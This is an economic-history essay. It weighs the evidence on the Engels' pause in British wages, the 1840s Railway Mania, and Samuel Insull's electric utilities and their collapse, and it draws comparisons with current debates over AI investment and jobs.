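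Health is even harder to include. Allen notes that builders put up industrial towns as cheaply as possible and that living conditions suffered. A family that moved to Manchester for higher pay also faced a greater risk of disease, which wage figures leave out. Lindert and Williamson argued that workers' gains after 1820 were large even after allowing for health and surroundings, but any such calculation has to put a price on illness and early death.

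### The argument over AI

The recent dispute began partly among people who favour new technology. In August 2025 the commentator James Pethokoukis wrote in the Washington Post that early mechanisation had mainly benefited factory owners, and that the long delay in sharing the gains had caused years of unrest. He worried that politicians would slow AI down if its gains were similarly delayed.

Robert Atkinson disputes the story of a fifty-year wait in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. He calls the story contested at best and possibly "simply wrong". He points to war debts, bad harvests and slow productivity growth, and argues there was too little new output for either workers or owners to capture.

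Atkinson is right that productivity grew slowly, and that writers often treat Allen's figures as settled when they are not. His evidence for rapid wage gains is weaker. He quotes an Economic History Review article, apparently Lindert and Williamson's, on large gains after 1820. But 1820 was about fifty years after Arkwright and Watt patented their machines, and Atkinson doesn't mention Feinstein's later and much lower estimates. He also cites Crafts's finding on labour's share as evidence that capitalists did not take most of the gains. That is true, but on the same figures capitalists took about as much as all workers combined.

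Atkinson also finds the name "Engels' pause" suspicious because of the suffering that followers of Marx and Engels caused. But Allen coined the name, and Engels's politics are not evidence about British wages in 1820. Allen's account also contradicts Marx's prediction that workers would keep getting poorer, because Allen has capitalists' investment eventually raising wages.

Writers who use the pause as a warning are often careless too, and they disagree about when it happened. Fortune (2026) says pay was stagnant for more than 50 years. The Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) describes real wages as largely flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s, while Project Syndicate (2026) gives the period as at least the last two decades of the eighteenth century. Their explanations also differ. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic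 Risks* (2026) blames workers' lack of bargaining power. This is close to Acemoglu and Johnson's view, but bargaining power plays no part in Allen's model.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If the cause was scarce capital, more investment would eventually raise wages, provided that machines still needed workers. An essay in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* (2026) ("Will Engels' pause happen again?"), points out that the machines in Allen's account did need workers, whereas AI may assist workers or replace them.

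In a June 2026 Financial Times column, *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, Sarah O'Connor doubts that the wage data can settle much about AI. She argues that the figures are patchy and that early industrial Britain had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. She also objects that national averages hide who lost, citing Schneider's research on the hand spinners as an example.

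The averages can still help test whether income shifted from labour to capital across the whole country, which present evidence doesn't prove. But O'Connor is right about particular trades. If one worker in twenty-five loses 60% of an average wage, roughly what happened to handloom weavers between 1806 and 1820, the national average falls by only 2.4%. Even at 0.15% a year, Crafts's growth rate for wages adjusted for consumer prices between 1800 and 1830, the average would recover in sixteen years even if the weavers regained none of their lost pay.

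Historians on both sides of the wage dispute accept that such losses were severe. Crafts, who denies that labour's share fell much, calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating". He also finds that new kinds of work were spreading. Lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. We can't tell from these figures how many weavers' or spinners' children got the better jobs.

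## Railway shares in Britain in the 1840s

Spinners, weavers and threshers suffered much of the harm from the machines that replaced them. In the railway boom of the 1840s, known as the Railway Mania, many of those harmed had bought shares in the new lines. The investors included Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

Britain's first modern passenger railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and a first railway boom followed in the mid-1830s. The boom seemed to have failed when share prices fell, but the lines eventually did well. By the early 1840s a few of them paid dividends of 10% a year, while government bonds paid about 3%. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that this success misled investors when the second, much larger boom began.

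| | Miles approved by Parliament | Miles open | Railway investment | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | £4.8 million | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | £5.0 million | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | £13.1 million | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | £30.0 million | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £43.9 million | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | £33.1 million | 5.7% |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £13.1 million | 2.5% |

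At the peak, investors put more than twice as much into railways as Britain spent on its armed forces, and nearly all of the money invested came from private individuals. For comparison, *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026) puts projected spending on AI infrastructure at 2–3% of GDP.

### From prospectus to Act of Parliament

To start a railway company, a group of promoters, often including a lawyer, published a prospectus in the newspapers. The prospectus described the route and its advantages, stated how much capital the promoters wanted, and listed the members of a committee, preferably including a nobleman or two. Readers applied for shares. According to *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012), successful applicants paid a deposit of 10% and received a certificate called scrip, which they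 could sell.

The company then needed an Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could limit the shareholders' liability and force landowners to sell. Promoters had to submit their plans by 30 November, along with a contract in which investors promised three-quarters of the capital. About 800 schemes met the deadline in 1845.

Until the spring of 1846, Parliament also required a forecast of revenue. Companies hired specialists called traffic takers to make it. Their standard method was to work out how many people travelled the route by stagecoach and assume that twice as many would go by train. This method had predicted revenues very well in the 1830s.

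Once the Act passed, the company started building and demanded the rest of the money from shareholders in instalments, known as "calls". For example, an investor who took 100 shares with a full price of £20 each might pay a deposit of £2 a share, followed by six calls of £3 a share.

| | Paid so far | Market value | Gain or loss | Still to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the deposit | £200 | £200 | none | £1,800 |
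| When the shares are in demand | £200 | £300 | £100 gain | £1,800 |
| After three calls | £1,100 | £900 | £200 loss | £900 |
| After six calls | £2,000 | £800 | £1,200 loss | none |

An investor who has paid the deposit on railway shares might still owe £1,800 over the next few years. If he sells while the shares are in demand, he makes 50% on his deposit. Gains like this drew people in. If he keeps the shares, he has to pay the £1,800 even while their price is falling. Selling later can still be costly, because the buyer takes on the remaining payments and so pays less for the shares. Odlyzko compares the deposit to an option, a small payment for the chance to join the full project. This option was risky because the first holders were also liable for the company's debts until Parliament approved it. Many people signed up for far more shares than they could pay for.

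### The railway press and its critics

Newspapers made a lot of money by printing railway companies' prospectuses as advertisements. Campbell, Turner and Walker calculate in *The Role of the Media in a Bubble* (2012) that advertisements filled 15% of the *Railway Times* in 1843 and 55% in 1845. By the autumn of 1845 Britain had more than two dozen railway papers, two of them daily.

Some papers also sold favourable articles, known as puffs. John Robertson founded the Railway Record in 1844 with a promise of integrity, impartiality and independence, and it became the most respected paper of its kind. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) describes how Robertson sued a lawyer in 1846 to recover twelve and a half pounds. The lawyer had written a puff for a railway he was promoting, and the Record had printed it as its own staff's work.

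The Economist warned in April 1845 that railway building would drain capital from the rest of the economy and that many shareholders would be unable to pay their calls. In July The Times asked, "Whence is to come all the money for the construction of the projected railways?" In November it published a supplement on 1,263 new schemes. These warnings were mostly about whether Britain could afford to build the lines. By then hardly anyone publicly questioned whether enough passengers and goods would use them, although critics had often done so in the 1830s.

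Charles Mackay wrote *Extraordinary Popular Delusions*, first published in 1841 and still the best-known book on financial manias. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) shows that, as editor of the Glasgow Argus, he was also one of the railway boom's keenest supporters. In October 1845 he contrasted railways with the South Sea Bubble of 1720, writing that for railways "the foundation is broad and secure". He thought Britain would eventually have more than 100,000 miles of line, but it never had many more than 20,000. He seems never to have backed his confidence in railway profits with figures, though he did prepare some for a daily newspaper he hoped to start. When he revised his book in 1852, he mentioned the Railway Mania in only one footnote.

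Campbell and colleagues tested whether press coverage moved share prices. They collected weekly prices for 591 railway stocks and used software to score Railway Times editorials from 1843 to 1850 by their share of positive words. For the four years around the peak, they also read the articles themselves and scored forecasts separately from reports of past events. They looked for changes in share prices over the four weeks after the coverage.

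Optimistic forecasts had no detectable effect on railway share prices. Good news about past events may have raised prices, and the tone of editorials tended to change after prices had moved. Many people at the time blamed The Times for the crash that began in October 1845, but Campbell and colleagues found that railway shares rose by an average of 0.38% in the week after its editorials on railways.

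This is good evidence that editorials did not move prices from week to week. But the study did not score the advertisements for tone, and it acknowledges that they may have helped the boom by making it easy to invest. A test covering four weeks at a time also could not detect a faith in railways that had built up over years.

### Why the shares fell

The best-known index of railway share prices peaked at 167.9 in the summer of 1845. By the end of 1849 it had fallen 64%, to 60.5. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which originally cost £50 and had risen to £120, were down to £20. She had her income from *Jane Eyre*, but thought many other shareholders had been "deprived almost of their daily bread".

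George Hudson, the "Railway King", ran several railways and was exposed in 1849 for falsifying accounts and taking shareholders' money. Odlyzko argues that false accounts only hid the losses for a while, though many histories blame the crash on fraud like Hudson's. The lines cost about 50% more to build than planned and earned 30–40% less, and running them took about half of their revenue instead of the planned 40%.

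The East Anglian Railway missed its forecasts by more than most. Its promoters told Parliament that construction would cost £8,786 a mile and that the line would earn £1,070 a mile each year. Construction cost £18,342 a mile, and as late as 1855 the line was earning only £687 a mile.

Dividends on ordinary railway shares averaged about 2.8% between 1849 and 1858. The investor in the example would have received £56 a year on his £2,000, instead of the £200 that a 10% dividend would have paid. Some other investors did much better. Companies short of cash borrowed at high interest and issued preference shares, which paid dividends before ordinary shares did. People who bought preference shares usually did well, as did the owners of small lines that larger companies bought at high prices.

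### Could investors have known?

Odlyzko thinks investors could have seen the losses coming if they had applied the traffic takers' method to the whole country. Stagecoach operators paid tax on the number of passengers their coaches could carry, and the statistician George Porter used the tax records to estimate that passengers travelled 358 million miles by coach in 1834. He published the figure in 1838, and it was widely known.

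Doubling Porter's figure gives 717 million miles of train travel. At the usually assumed fare of 2 pence a mile, that would bring in about £6 million a year. Railways in 1845 earned £56 from goods for every £100 from passengers, so goods would add about £3 million.

| Railway revenue for about 1851 | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Traffic takers' method applied to the whole country | 9 |
| Traffic takers' forecasts for all the lines, added together | at least 24 |
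| Revenue needed for the 10% dividends investors hoped for | 30–60 |
| Actual revenue in 1851 | 14.4 |

The forecast for a single line could look reasonable even when the forecasts for all lines added up to an impossible total, probably because rival companies were counting the same travellers. For example, the promoters of a branch to Harrogate expected it to earn £20,000 a year. It earned about half that because by then two other railways also served the town.

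In October 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner calculated in the Edinburgh Review that existing lines earning £3,000 a mile each year made a profit of only about 5%. For 9,000 miles of railway to do as well, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on them, and railways were then earning £7.5 million. Lardner put these figures in the middle of a 53-page article and moved on to another subject, and investors took no notice.

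Odlyzko goes too far in concluding that by the middle of 1846 investors had enough information to know "for certain" that their hopes were unrealistic. The method predicted £9 million from a network of about 12,000 miles, but the railways earned £14.4 million from fewer than 7,000, mainly because goods traffic grew much faster than the method allowed for. The comparison should still have worried anyone counting on £30 million. It was less useful to people who bought at the peak in the summer of 1845, when, as Odlyzko accepts, the evidence was less conclusive.

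Campbell and Turner use subscriber lists that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846 to challenge the idea that naive people funded the boom and insiders then cheated them. Women and clergymen, whom writers often portray as the typical victims, provided only 1.2% of the capital. Merchants provided 31%, and the richest 4% of subscribers provided half. At least 31% of the Scottish subscribers already owned bank shares.

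These lists probably make investors look more experienced than they were. The 1846 list, from the height of the boom, leaves out everyone who subscribed less than £2,000. Subscribers could also sell their scrip, and the lists don't show who bought it. A group's share of the capital is also a poor guide to how many people were hurt, since a widow who lost her whole savings of £100 hardly affects the total.

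Members of the committees that promoted new lines provided 18.5% of the capital in their own schemes and nearly a third of the capital in all new schemes. Their investments at first did no better than other people's and in the long run did worse, while directors of established railways chose better investments. Most promoters therefore seem to have believed in what they were selling, though share prices don't show what they earned from legal fees or from selling land to the company.

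Inexperienced investors fared worse than experienced ones. Campbell and Turner compared lists of Great Western Railway shareholders from 1843, 1845 and 1848 to see who had probably bought cheaply and sold in time. They found more losers than gainers. Women and people without business experience were more likely to have lost, and merchants were more likely to have gained.

The two accounts are compatible, because Campbell and Turner show that many investors had experience, and Odlyzko shows that experience could mislead them. An investor who had held railway shares through the slump after the first boom had learned that sceptics were wrong and that waiting was profitable.

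### Landowners, labourers, tenants and coachmen

Landowners dominated Parliament and could hold up a railway's Act. The House of Lords rejected the London and Birmingham Railway in 1832 and approved it a year later. Peter Lecount, an engineer on the line, wrote that the means its directors had used to win approval "must be left to the imagination of the reader". Railway directors routinely reserved shares for landowners who might object. The high price of land was one reason British railways cost more than most foreign ones, so part of what shareholders lost went to landowners.

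In 1847 railway companies employed about twice as many construction workers as the British Army had soldiers. The pay was good by the standards of the time, but the work was dangerous. Between 1839 and 1845, at least 32 men from a workforce of around 1,000 died building the first Woodhead Tunnel through the Pennines, and about 140 were seriously injured. In 1846 a Commons committee recommended making companies pay for deaths and injuries on their works, but Parliament did not act. By 1850 spending on construction had fallen by 70%, and many of the men must have had to look for other work.

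In towns, companies preferred to build through poor districts, where land was cheaper. The law compensated the owner of a demolished house, but a family renting it by the week usually got little more than notice to leave. Until 1853, promoters did not have to state how many working people they would displace. The historian H. J. Dyos later added up their figures for London from 1853 to 1901 and got a total of about 76,000 people, though companies had good reason to undercount. Nobody has a comparable figure for the 1840s.

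Stagecoaches lost most of their long-distance business. The total distance they ran fell 38%, from 48 million miles in 1836 to 30 million in 1849. Coaches moved to shorter routes because railway passengers still needed to get to the station, so the trade did not collapse as handloom weaving had. The number of horses in Britain kept growing. These totals don't record what happened to coachmen and innkeepers on the old main roads.

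The boom also hurt people with no connection to railways. Railway companies' demand for money pushed up interest rates, and many people partly blamed the companies for the financial panic of 1847. A depression followed in 1848, although bad harvests also contributed to the crisis.

### Did the country get a bargain?

The Economist wrote in 1855 that railways were an honour to the country but that "commercially, they are great failures". Many writers now draw a comforting lesson from this. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* summarises the experience of railways, electricity and telecoms as "Investors lost, but society won." Krugman's *Technology Bubbles* (2025) also uses the Railway Mania to show that a technology can transform an economy without rewarding the companies that introduce it.

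Britain's railway network more than trebled between 1844 and 1852. Trains were safer than stagecoaches and cheaper per mile, and Crafts estimates that railways accounted for most of steam's contribution to growth in these decades.

The investors' unintended subsidy to railway customers can be estimated roughly. Investors put about £180 million into railways between the end of 1843 and the end of 1853. A normal return on shares was 5%, but ordinary shareholders got 2.8%. If all the money had gone into ordinary shares, the shortfall would have been about £4 million a year. Passengers and shippers paid £17 million in 1853, so they would have had to pay up to a quarter more to give investors a normal return. The increase needed was probably smaller, because bondholders and owners of preference shares did better than ordinary shareholders.

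But some of the money investors lost brought the public no benefit, because it went on inflated land prices, lawyers' fees and lines that duplicated each other. Odlyzko cites the economic historian Mark Casson, who argues that Britain could have designed a more efficient network. In France the government chose the routes and let private companies build and run the railways for a fixed period, after which they became state property.

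Without the boom, Britain would still have built many of the lines, but more slowly. In 1846 the merchant and politician James Morrison predicted that railways might make a profit of £28 million a year on £560 million of capital in "some 20 or 30 years". They reached that capital in 1872 and that profit in 1875. Morrison wanted to limit investment to about £28 million a year, which would have spread construction over a longer period and probably spared many shareholders from losses. The boom mainly gave the country its network some years sooner, which is a much smaller benefit than having railways at all.

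The bargain also depended on how long the railways lasted. In 1845 they earned £2,499 per mile of line. This fell to £1,833 in 1848 as new lines opened, and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856. Companies had to replace worn-out rails and locomotives, but the tunnels, bridges and embankments were still in good order when traffic caught up, and many are in use today. If everything had worn out in five or six years, most of what the boom built would have needed replacing before there was enough traffic to pay for it, and investors who had just lost their savings would have had little reason to pay again. Kshirsagar warns that the boom in generative AI may not leave society with the same lasting benefit.

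## Electric power in the United States, 1880s–1930s

By the 1920s, the American electricity industry had been promoting its product for forty years, first as a better light, then as cheap power for streetcars and factories, then as help for housewives, and finally as an investment for its own customers. Many Americans who bought shares in electricity companies that decade fared much like the British railway shareholders of the 1840s, who lost heavily on lines that went on carrying passengers for generations.

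### Edison's campaign against alternating current

Thomas Edison promoted his light bulb by letting people see it. Visitors crowded into his laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, at the end of 1879. In September 1882 he opened the country's first central power station, on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan. *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005) reports that the station lit 106 lamps at Drexel Morgan, the bank of Edison's financier J. P. Morgan, and 52 at The New York Times, so bankers and journalists could judge the new light at their own desks.

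Edison's system used direct current at about 100 volts. A wire loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current, and a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. At 2,300 volts, the current is one twenty-third as large, so the same wire loses about 1/530 as much energy. Edison had no practical way to raise the voltage of direct current for transmission and lower it again for customers, so each station could serve only customers within about a mile. George Westinghouse's rival system used alternating current, whose voltage transformers could raise and lower.

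Edison wrote in 1889 that he would like to ban the rival system of alternating currents because they were "as unnecessary as they are dangerous". Harold Brown, an engineer who had help from Edison's laboratory, killed dogs, calves and a horse with alternating current in front of witnesses. In 1890 New York State used Westinghouse generators for the first execution by electric chair.

Early electric wiring killed linemen, passers-by and householders, though the number of deaths is uncertain. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died among the wires above a Manhattan street as a lunchtime crowd watched. Much of the risk came from high voltage in badly insulated overhead wires, and some street lights ran on high-voltage direct current. Edison argued that burying the dangerous wires would only move the deaths to manholes, houses and shops, although his own mains already ran underground.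 The remedy he wanted would also have put his competitors out of business. Gas companies encouraged the fear of electricity too, even though gas lamps caused more fires and deaths.

New York took down many unsafe wires and made companies bury others, and for part of the winter of 1889–90 much of the city went back to gaslight. Insurers also improved safety. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters had issued wiring rules in 1881, and owners who followed them paid less for fire insurance.

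The Chicago world's fair of 1893 did much to settle the dispute between alternating and direct current. Its brightly lit "White City" ran on alternating current, and a new Westinghouse machine, the rotary converter, turned some of it into direct current for motors and appliances. Power companies could now send electricity over long distances while their customers kept the direct-current equipment they already had.

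### Why Samuel Insull wanted daytime customers

In 1892 Samuel Insull, an Englishman who had been Edison's private secretary, became president of Chicago Edison, one of about thirty small electricity companies in the city. He bought his main rivals and quietly acquired exclusive rights to buy from every American maker of electrical equipment, which kept new competitors out. He also cut his rates, often before anyone asked him to.

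He could afford this because most of the cost of electricity was fixed. A company had to build enough capacity for the busiest moment of the day, and paid for it even when it stood idle. Engineers measure how well a company uses its capacity by its load factor:

Load factor = average demand ÷ peak demand

Suppose a town's homes use 1,000 kilowatts of lighting for four hours every evening. Each kilowatt of capacity costs the power company $50 a year, and fuel costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The company then finds a factory that needs 1,000 kilowatts for eight hours a day.

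| | Lighting only | Factory runs by day | Factory hours include the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 1,000 kW | 1,000 kW | 2,000 kW |
| Electricity sold per day | 4,000 kWh | 12,000 kWh | 12,000 kWh |
| Load factor | 17% | 50% | 25% |
| Capacity cost per year | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Capacity cost per kWh | 3.4 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Fuel cost per kWh | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |
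| Total cost per kWh | 4.4 cents | 2.1 cents | 3.3 cents |

Serving the daytime factory adds only fuel costs, so the company gains from any price above 1 cent. If it charges the factory 1.5 cents, the extra half-cent brings in $14,600 a year towards the cost of capacity. Households then need to pay only 3.4 cents instead of 4.4. Households still pay more than twice the factory's rate, but both are better off if the company passes the saving on.

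Insull's best daytime customers were streetcar and elevated railway companies, which by 1908 took about two-thirds of his output. He adopted a meter that recorded each customer's peak demand, and charged separately for peak and total use. The price of his electricity fell from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 2.5 cents in 1909. If the 1909 figure is an average that includes the railways' bulk purchases, the price for households fell less than this.

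US households paid about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour on average in 1930, several times as much as large industrial users. Supplying many small customers cost more, since each needed a meter and a connection. But factories also had more bargaining power because they could generate their own electricity, as most did until the 1910s. Data centres now use so much power that how to divide these costs fairly is again in dispute.

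Load factor also explains why power companies sold appliances. A housewife who ironed in the morning used capacity that would otherwise have stood idle until dusk. Insull's sales staff promoted irons, vacuum cleaners, toasters, coffee percolators and washing machines, and electricity use per customer in Chicago more than doubled between 1915 and 1925.

### Regulation, shares and school lessons

In 1898 Insull surprised other electricity executives by asking for state regulation. He proposed that each company have a monopoly in its area and charge its costs plus a reasonable profit, with a state commission checking the rates. He argued that competition duplicated expensive equipment and frightened investors, so companies had to pay more to borrow.

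His colleagues were unenthusiastic until city governments began building their own power plants. The number of municipal plants rose from 400 in 1896 to more than 1,250 a decade later. In 1907 the industry's trade body, the National Electric Light Association, endorsed regulation as a way to avoid public ownership. Wisconsin began regulating electricity companies that year, and by 1914 forty-five states had some form of utility regulation. State regulation gave the companies secure monopolies, but *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), by the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland, compared states with and without commissions and found no clear effect on electricity rates.

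After the First World War, Insull found another way to discourage public ownership. He had run the Illinois campaign to sell war bonds, and he kept its publicity staff to promote the power companies and sell their shares to customers. One sales pitch was "if the light shines, you know your money is safe." In 1921 his publicity chief claimed that the number of Illinois residents who owned utility securities had risen from 50,000 to nearly 500,000 in two years, and presented this as a warning to politicians who attacked the companies. Most of the shares sold to customers carried no vote, so Insull gained allies without giving up control.

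In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry. Insull had paid $125,000 towards the Senate campaign of the chairman of the Illinois commission that regulated his companies, and the scandal had helped critics make their case. The inquiry lasted seven years and filled 84 volumes, including one on utilities' efforts to influence public opinion. Industry committees had supplied schools with booklets, pressed publishers to change textbooks that favoured public ownership, paid professors, and sent newspapers ready-made articles while buying advertising from them. Merlin Aylesworth, the trade association's managing director, had told colleagues not to worry about the cost because "the public pays the expense". Customers largely did pay, because companies could count publicity as a business expense and recover it through their rates.

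### Why factories gained late

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that all the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working. Turning them used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and one breakdown could stop a whole floor.

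American factories started using electric motors in about 1883, but at first they put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some factories installed "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A few gave every machine its own motor, but this "unit drive" became the most common method only after the First World War.

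Devine's figures on motors and output, with 1899 set at 100 for the last three columns, show how late most of the gain came:

| | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Factory output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 158 | 139 | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 222 | 174 | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 364 | 165 | 220 |

Salesmen at first promised factory owners lower coal bills, much as Boulton and Watt had done. Group drive typically saved 20–25% of the coal, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so this reduced total costs by less than 1%. Rearranging the factory brought a much larger benefit. With unit drive, owners could place machines in the order of the work, use overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and let in more light. Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia reported in 1901 that electric drive often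 raised output by 20–30% with the same workers, machines and floor space. The head of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

Most owners still waited for decades, for good reasons. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines to work with motors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, write that replacing a steam-powered factory that still worked well was usually unprofitable. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper from about 1914–1917, and high investment in the 1920s gave firms a chance to build new, often single-storey, factories around electric motors.

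Manufacturing output relative to labour and capital combined had grown by less than 1% a year for about thirty years. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. This is strong evidence of a common cause. Electricity is one possibility. Another is Ford's assembly-line methods, which were spreading in the same years and worked better when power reached the machines through electric wires rather than rotating shafts.

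Workers gained sooner than they had in Britain's cotton mills. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly pay, adjusted for prices, was 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright link this mainly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which the First World War interrupted and new laws then restricted. Employers could no longer count on a million new arrivals a year. The new factories also favoured experienced workers, because a mistake in one place could disrupt the whole flow of production. But total hours worked in factories fell by 5% between 1919 and 1929, even though output rose by 64%.

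### Did appliances give housewives more leisure?

Advertisers presented appliances as electrical servants that would free women from housework. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that appliances made housework less exhausting but did little to shorten it, partly because standards rose. A family with a washing machine changed its clothes and sheets more often. Appliances also replaced other people's help. Many housewives had paid a laundress or sent washing out, and husbands and sons had carried rugs outside to beat them. With a washing machine and a vacuum cleaner, the housewife did these jobs alone.

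Time-use surveys at first suggested that the hours spent on housework had barely changed. In *Time Spent in Housework* (1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. The economist Valerie Ramey combined a larger set of surveys in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009). She estimated that women of prime working age spent about six fewer hours a week on work at home in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve fewer by 2005. Men's time rose by about thirteen hours a week over the century.

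Ramey's figures include women with paid jobs, who do less housework, while Vanek's cover only full-time housewives. The average time women spent on housework could therefore fall as more women took jobs, even if full-time housewives still worked long weeks. Cowan was right that the machines of the 1920s did not bring the promised leisure, but her argument fits the decades after 1965 less well. If appliances made it easier for married women to take jobs, as some economists think, part of the benefit came as income and independence instead of free time.

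### How Insull's companies failed

Insull and his competitors expanded through holding companies, which own shares in other companies. *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (Kent, 1993) gives an example in which each holding company owns all the voting shares of the company below it. Every company raises half its money from bonds, a quarter from preferred shares with fixed dividends and no vote, and a quarter from voting shares.

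| | Assets | Cost of all the voting shares |
|---|---|---|
| Three power companies | $30,000,000 | $7,500,000 |
| First holding company | $7,500,000 | $1,875,000 |
| Second holding company | $1,875,000 | $468,750 |
| Third holding company | $468,750 | $117,188 |

An investor can control $30 million of power stations and wires by paying $117,188 for the voting shares at the top. If the power companies rise in value by 5%, or $1.5 million, that investor gets the entire gain, which is almost thirteen times the original stake. But a fall of 0.4% wipes the stake out. Real pyramids of holding companies commonly had five or six levels, and some had twelve.

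Customers helped pay for these pyramids. The Federal Trade Commission found that holding companies charged their own power companies excessive fees for engineering and management, which those power companies had to recover through rates. It also concluded that companies with combined assets of $8.5 billion had overvalued those assets by at least $1.5 billion. Regulators often missed such inflation when they set rates. A 1939 speech in the SEC Historical Society's archive gives the example of an Insull company that paid about $23 million for a utility in Gary, Indiana, whose accounts listed physical assets of $7.5 million.

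Insull told a financial journalist in the late 1920s that a disastrous slump in electricity was "practically inconceivable". In the Depression, electricity companies' revenue fell by only 6%, compared with 63% for manufacturers, but his pyramid of companies carried so much debt that even a small fall was dangerous. He had also added two more investment companies at the top to stop the financier Cyrus Eaton from taking control, then agreed in 1930 to buy Eaton out for $56 million. He borrowed part of the money from New York banks, pledging shares in his companies as security. When share prices plunged in late 1931, Insull ran out of shares to pledge and the banks took over.

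Insull resigned in June 1932 and left for Europe. After his return, juries acquitted him in two trials and a judge threw out a third case. He had lost his own fortune as well, which suggests that he believed what he told investors.

*Losses to the Public in The Insull Collapse* (Taylor, 1962) traced each security until 1946 and found that investors had lost $638 million of $2,647 million, or 24.1%. Cudahy and Henderson's statement that the collapse wiped out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders is therefore too strong for the group as a whole, as is Shackell's, in *Today's AI hype has echoes of a devastating technology boom and bust*, that they "lost everything". But Taylor's figure excludes missed interest and dividends, and applies only to investors who held on for fourteen years. Anyone who had to sell in 1932 probably did much worse.

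Losses also depended on what people had bought. The power companies remained fairly sound, and almost all the losses were in the holding companies and investment trusts above them. Time's *After Insull* describes the reorganisation of Middle West Utilities, the largest of the failed holding companies. Its 600,000 shareholders had put in $220 million and received about 300,000 shares in the new company, while banks and bondholders took the other 3 million. Two Chicago firms soon paid $12 a share, which valued the old shareholders' portion at about $3.6 million, less than 2% of their investment.

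### The 1935 Act and power for farms

State commissions could set the rates of local power companies but had little authority over the interstate holding companies that owned them. They also had too few staff, and Supreme Court rulings barred states from regulating electricity sold across state lines. By 1930, nineteen holding companies controlled 90% of the country's power companies.

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 made holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a new federal regulator. According to Karst's *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)*, the SEC could limit a company to a single region. It could also dissolve any company that failed to show within five years that it served an efficient local function, a provision opponents called the "death sentence". Holding companies fought the law in court for years. The SEC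 eventually broke up three giant groups that had controlled about half of the country's generating capacity, leaving about forty-five regional, state or local companies.

The Act protected investors and existing customers but did nothing for people without electricity. By the mid-1930s, half a century after the Pearl Street station opened, most town homes had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did. Power companies considered rural lines unprofitable because there were so few customers per mile, and they often asked farmers to pay for construction. Most farm families still pumped water by hand and heated their wash water over a fire.

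President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935, and Congress made it permanent a year later. It expected to lend mainly to private companies, but they showed little interest, so most of its loans went to cooperatives that farmers set up and owned. Private companies had estimated that rural lines cost up to about $2,000 a mile. Cooperatives used simpler designs and signed up whole districts at once, which brought the cost below $1,000 a mile. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, and about nine in ten by the early 1950s.

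## Dial telephones and container ports in the United States

Electric motors changed factory work in many trades, but telephone companies and Pacific coast shipping firms each automated a single trade. Both planned the change well in advance and knew whose work it would replace. Telephone operators who lost their jobs got some help finding new ones, while registered dockers got a fund of about $29 million for guaranteed pay and early pensions.

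### From personal service to the dial

Early telephone callers lifted the receiver and asked an operator for a number. She connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In a big city, she did this several hundred times an hour at busy periods. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. In the dial system that developed from it, turning the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of mechanical selectors to the right line.

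AT&T's Bell System, the group of local companies that served most big cities, relied on operators for nearly thirty more years. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) describes how these companies promoted operators as a personal service. An operator knew her 50 to 100 customers by name, took messages, made wake-up calls and summoned the police. Bell's smaller competitors promoted automatic calling as cheaper, more private and free of operators' mistakes.

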